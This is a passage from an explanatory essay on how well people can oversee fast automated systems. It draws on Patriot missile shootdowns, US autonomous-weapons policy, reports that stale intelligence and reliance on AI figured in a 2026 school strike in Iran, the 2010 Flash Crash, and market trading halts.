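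The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, from the published summary of the investigation, that two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) also traced the shootdown to the operators at two batteries. The summary gave no details of the violation and didn't explain the misidentification, so this case shows less about what the operators could have done.

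The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. At one in 1,000, more than four-fifths would have been wrong.

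The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, and better information about the surrounding airspace. For the Tornado crew, better information mattered at least as much as more control, because an operator with full control who saw the same symbol and got no reply might well have fired too.

### The US rule on human judgment

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target.

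| Category in the directive | Who selects the target | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Choose the targets, while software may find, track and rank them |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and end an engagement |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Set the task beforehand, with no guaranteed means of overriding it |

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) matches the human on the loop most closely to the operator-supervised category. The directive defines this category by the operator's ability to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is close to the time condition but looser, because a weapon could hit one wrong target and still qualify if the operator could stop it before the damage became unacceptable. Stopping the weapon after its first shot would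 have been too late for the Tornado's crew.

The directive also relies on limits set in advance. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review, much like the earlier rule for updating a purchasing model. But the directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The exemption makes military sense because a person may be too slow to approve each interception, but it also reduces senior scrutiny where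 the operator has the least time to intervene.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to this policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Defense Secretary how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

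Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. But in July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established, though it noted that "appropriate levels" had never been clearly defined.

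The Senate committee's draft defence bill would add more specific duties. It would require weapons to have a means of intervention or termination and a fail-safe mechanism for manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill still doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. The duties that the Arms Control Association lists also don't include a minimum time for the operator to decide.

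The June memorandum also limits who can stop a system by barring companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). A supplier that discovered a serious fault could presumably still warn the military, but could not switch the model off.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time a person has to judge a target depends on how the target was found. The US military doctrine manual *Joint Targeting* distinguishes *deliberate targeting*, for targets that planners already know about, from *dynamic targeting*, for targets that appear, or that planners identify, too late for the normal planning cycle.

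In deliberate targeting, analysts develop a file on each target and *vet* it by checking the accuracy of the intelligence. Planners then *validate* the target by checking that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Approved targets go on a list, and a commander can schedule a strike for later. In dynamic targeting, the staff have to find a target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, attack and assess the result, sometimes within minutes.

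| | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Typical example | A command building | A missile launcher that has just left its shelter |
| Time for review | Often days or longer | Often minutes |
| Main danger for an approval | The facts change between vetting and attack | The staff misidentify the target in haste |
| Most useful safeguard | A fresh check just before the attack | Longer observation, and a way to abort |

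Deliberate targeting allows a more careful review, but it also produces much older approvals. The last person in the chain may approve in seconds what someone else checked years ago.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

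That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each one, because several can review at once and planners may have vetted many of the targets before the war. Checking 1,000 targets for three minutes each would take 50 hours, or seven people each working an eight-hour shift, while analyzing each target for four hours would take 500 such shifts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review was adequate without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and what they checked.

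On the same day, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, but the figures and findings come from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to those officials, the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, though the newsletter's headline names only AI. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings.

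The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

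| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Did a strike hit the school? | Yes, on 28 February, though counts of the dead vary |
| Has the Pentagon investigated? | Yes, but it had not published its findings by late November |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Officials have told the press so, without public confirmation |
| Did reliance on AI contribute? | Officials have told the press so, and Palantir disputes that its software was at fault |
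| Did Maven or an AI model propose this target? | Not publicly established |
| Who approved it, and what did they see? | Not publicly established |

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

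These statements are compatible with the officials' account. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old error, and a person can make the final decision based on an old photograph. Amodei says a human was in the loop, but he doesn't say what that person had time to check.

The directive might not have required a senior review of such a system either. If Maven only proposes and ranks targets and a person selects each one, it resembles a semi-autonomous system, a category the directive exempts. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

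### What the approver of an old entry had approved

The public evidence doesn't establish how the Minab school became a target, but the reports of outdated intelligence raise the question of whether any list vetted in advance is still accurate when it is used.

Suppose an analyst correctly identifies a building in a satellite photograph as a barracks, and planners put it on a list. Two years later the army leaves and the building becomes a school. Three years after that, a commander approves an attack on everything on the list.

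The analyst's approval was valid until the army left. The commander gave approval after that, so it was wrong from the start. In the terms used earlier, the commander authorised the attack on this building but examined at most the list. The commander relied on the vetting procedure and assumed that somebody kept the entries current.

The commander might have approved an attack on "the building at these coordinates" or on "the barracks at these coordinates". If the approval was for whatever building is there, it still covers the school, although the only reason for the attack is gone. If it was for the barracks, it no longer covers anything, because the barracks is not there. Missiles follow coordinates, so the weapon would hit the school even if the commander meant to approve only an attack on the barracks.

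A long list is likely to contain errors of this kind even when each one is rare. Suppose each building on a list of 1,000 has a 0.2% chance each year of passing from military to civilian use. After five years, about ten entries will be wrong. A commander who checked a random sample of 20 would probably find none of them.

An entry should therefore include the date of its evidence and the condition it depends on, such as continued military use. It should lapse unless a recent image confirms that condition, because a new signature does not update old evidence.

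The power to abort is a weaker safeguard here. Recent versions of the Tomahawk, the type of missile in Erfan's account, can change course in flight, so an operator may have many minutes to divert one. But nobody will use that time unless new information arrives. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but this duty also takes effect only once somebody has noticed. The protocol's separate requirement that attackers do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand is more relevant to an old entry. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions.

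### The Flash Crash of 2010

Financial markets often don't meet the time condition, so exchanges use software to stop trading. The best-known case is the *Flash Crash* of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

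At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This was a kind of approved limit, but a poor one, because volume rose as other traders' software passed contracts rapidly back and forth, so the program sold faster.

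Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price of the contract fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

Five seconds is far too short for a person to find out what is happening. The pause probably helped because it interrupted the chain of automated selling and let buyers' orders collect. The investor's program kept selling after the pause, but prices were rising.

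Many trading firms had automatic pauses that gave traders and risk managers time to assess the market before their systems resumed. But when many firms paused or withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers. Sell orders were then matched with *stub quotes*, token offers that nobody expects to be used, and some shares sold for a penny. Although each pause was prudent for the individual firm, together they helped cause the second part of the crash.

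Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. This spared investors some absurd losses, but the cutoff was arbitrary, since a trade 59% away stood. It also hurt traders who had bought shares in the panic and already resold them, because a cancelled purchase left them owing shares they didn't have. Firms told the regulators that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled had made them less willing to trade. The prospect of reversal can therefore discourage buyers whose purchases would help to stop a fall in prices.

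### Trading halts and their side effects

In June 2010, US exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 a rule called *limit up-limit down* replaced this. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, generally 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

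Trading can also halt across the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Under these rules, software detects the fall and stops the market in a fraction of a second, so people don't have to react that quickly. They then have five or 15 minutes to look for errors, read the news and decide what to buy or sell. The halt doesn't guarantee that they will decide well, and trading can resume without any one person approving it.

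Evidence on the effects of halts is mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the pauses in the trading of individual US shares introduced after the Flash Crash. They found that pauses tended to break price trends, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

Halts can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these funds hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to price them while some of those shares were not trading. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

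A third concern is the *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so bring it closer. This seemed to happen in China in January 2016, under a new rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, when the session lasted less than half an hour. On both days, the fall from 5% to 7% came within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two thresholds were so close that traders had an obvious reason to sell quickly.

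The US market reached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The group was partly judging its own members' rules, and four halts in one month are a small sample. Still, the gap between the 7% and 13% thresholds left much more room than China's rule did, and the market did not reach 13% on any of the four days.

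The purchasing company could use a similar halt. Software might suspend ordering if the agent places more than ten orders in an hour, or if a price moves by more than 20% in five minutes. Unlike an exchange, the company could require the reviewer to approve the restart. The reviewer would have until the factory runs out of components to decide, so the company should set the thresholds low enough to halt the agent while some stock remains.
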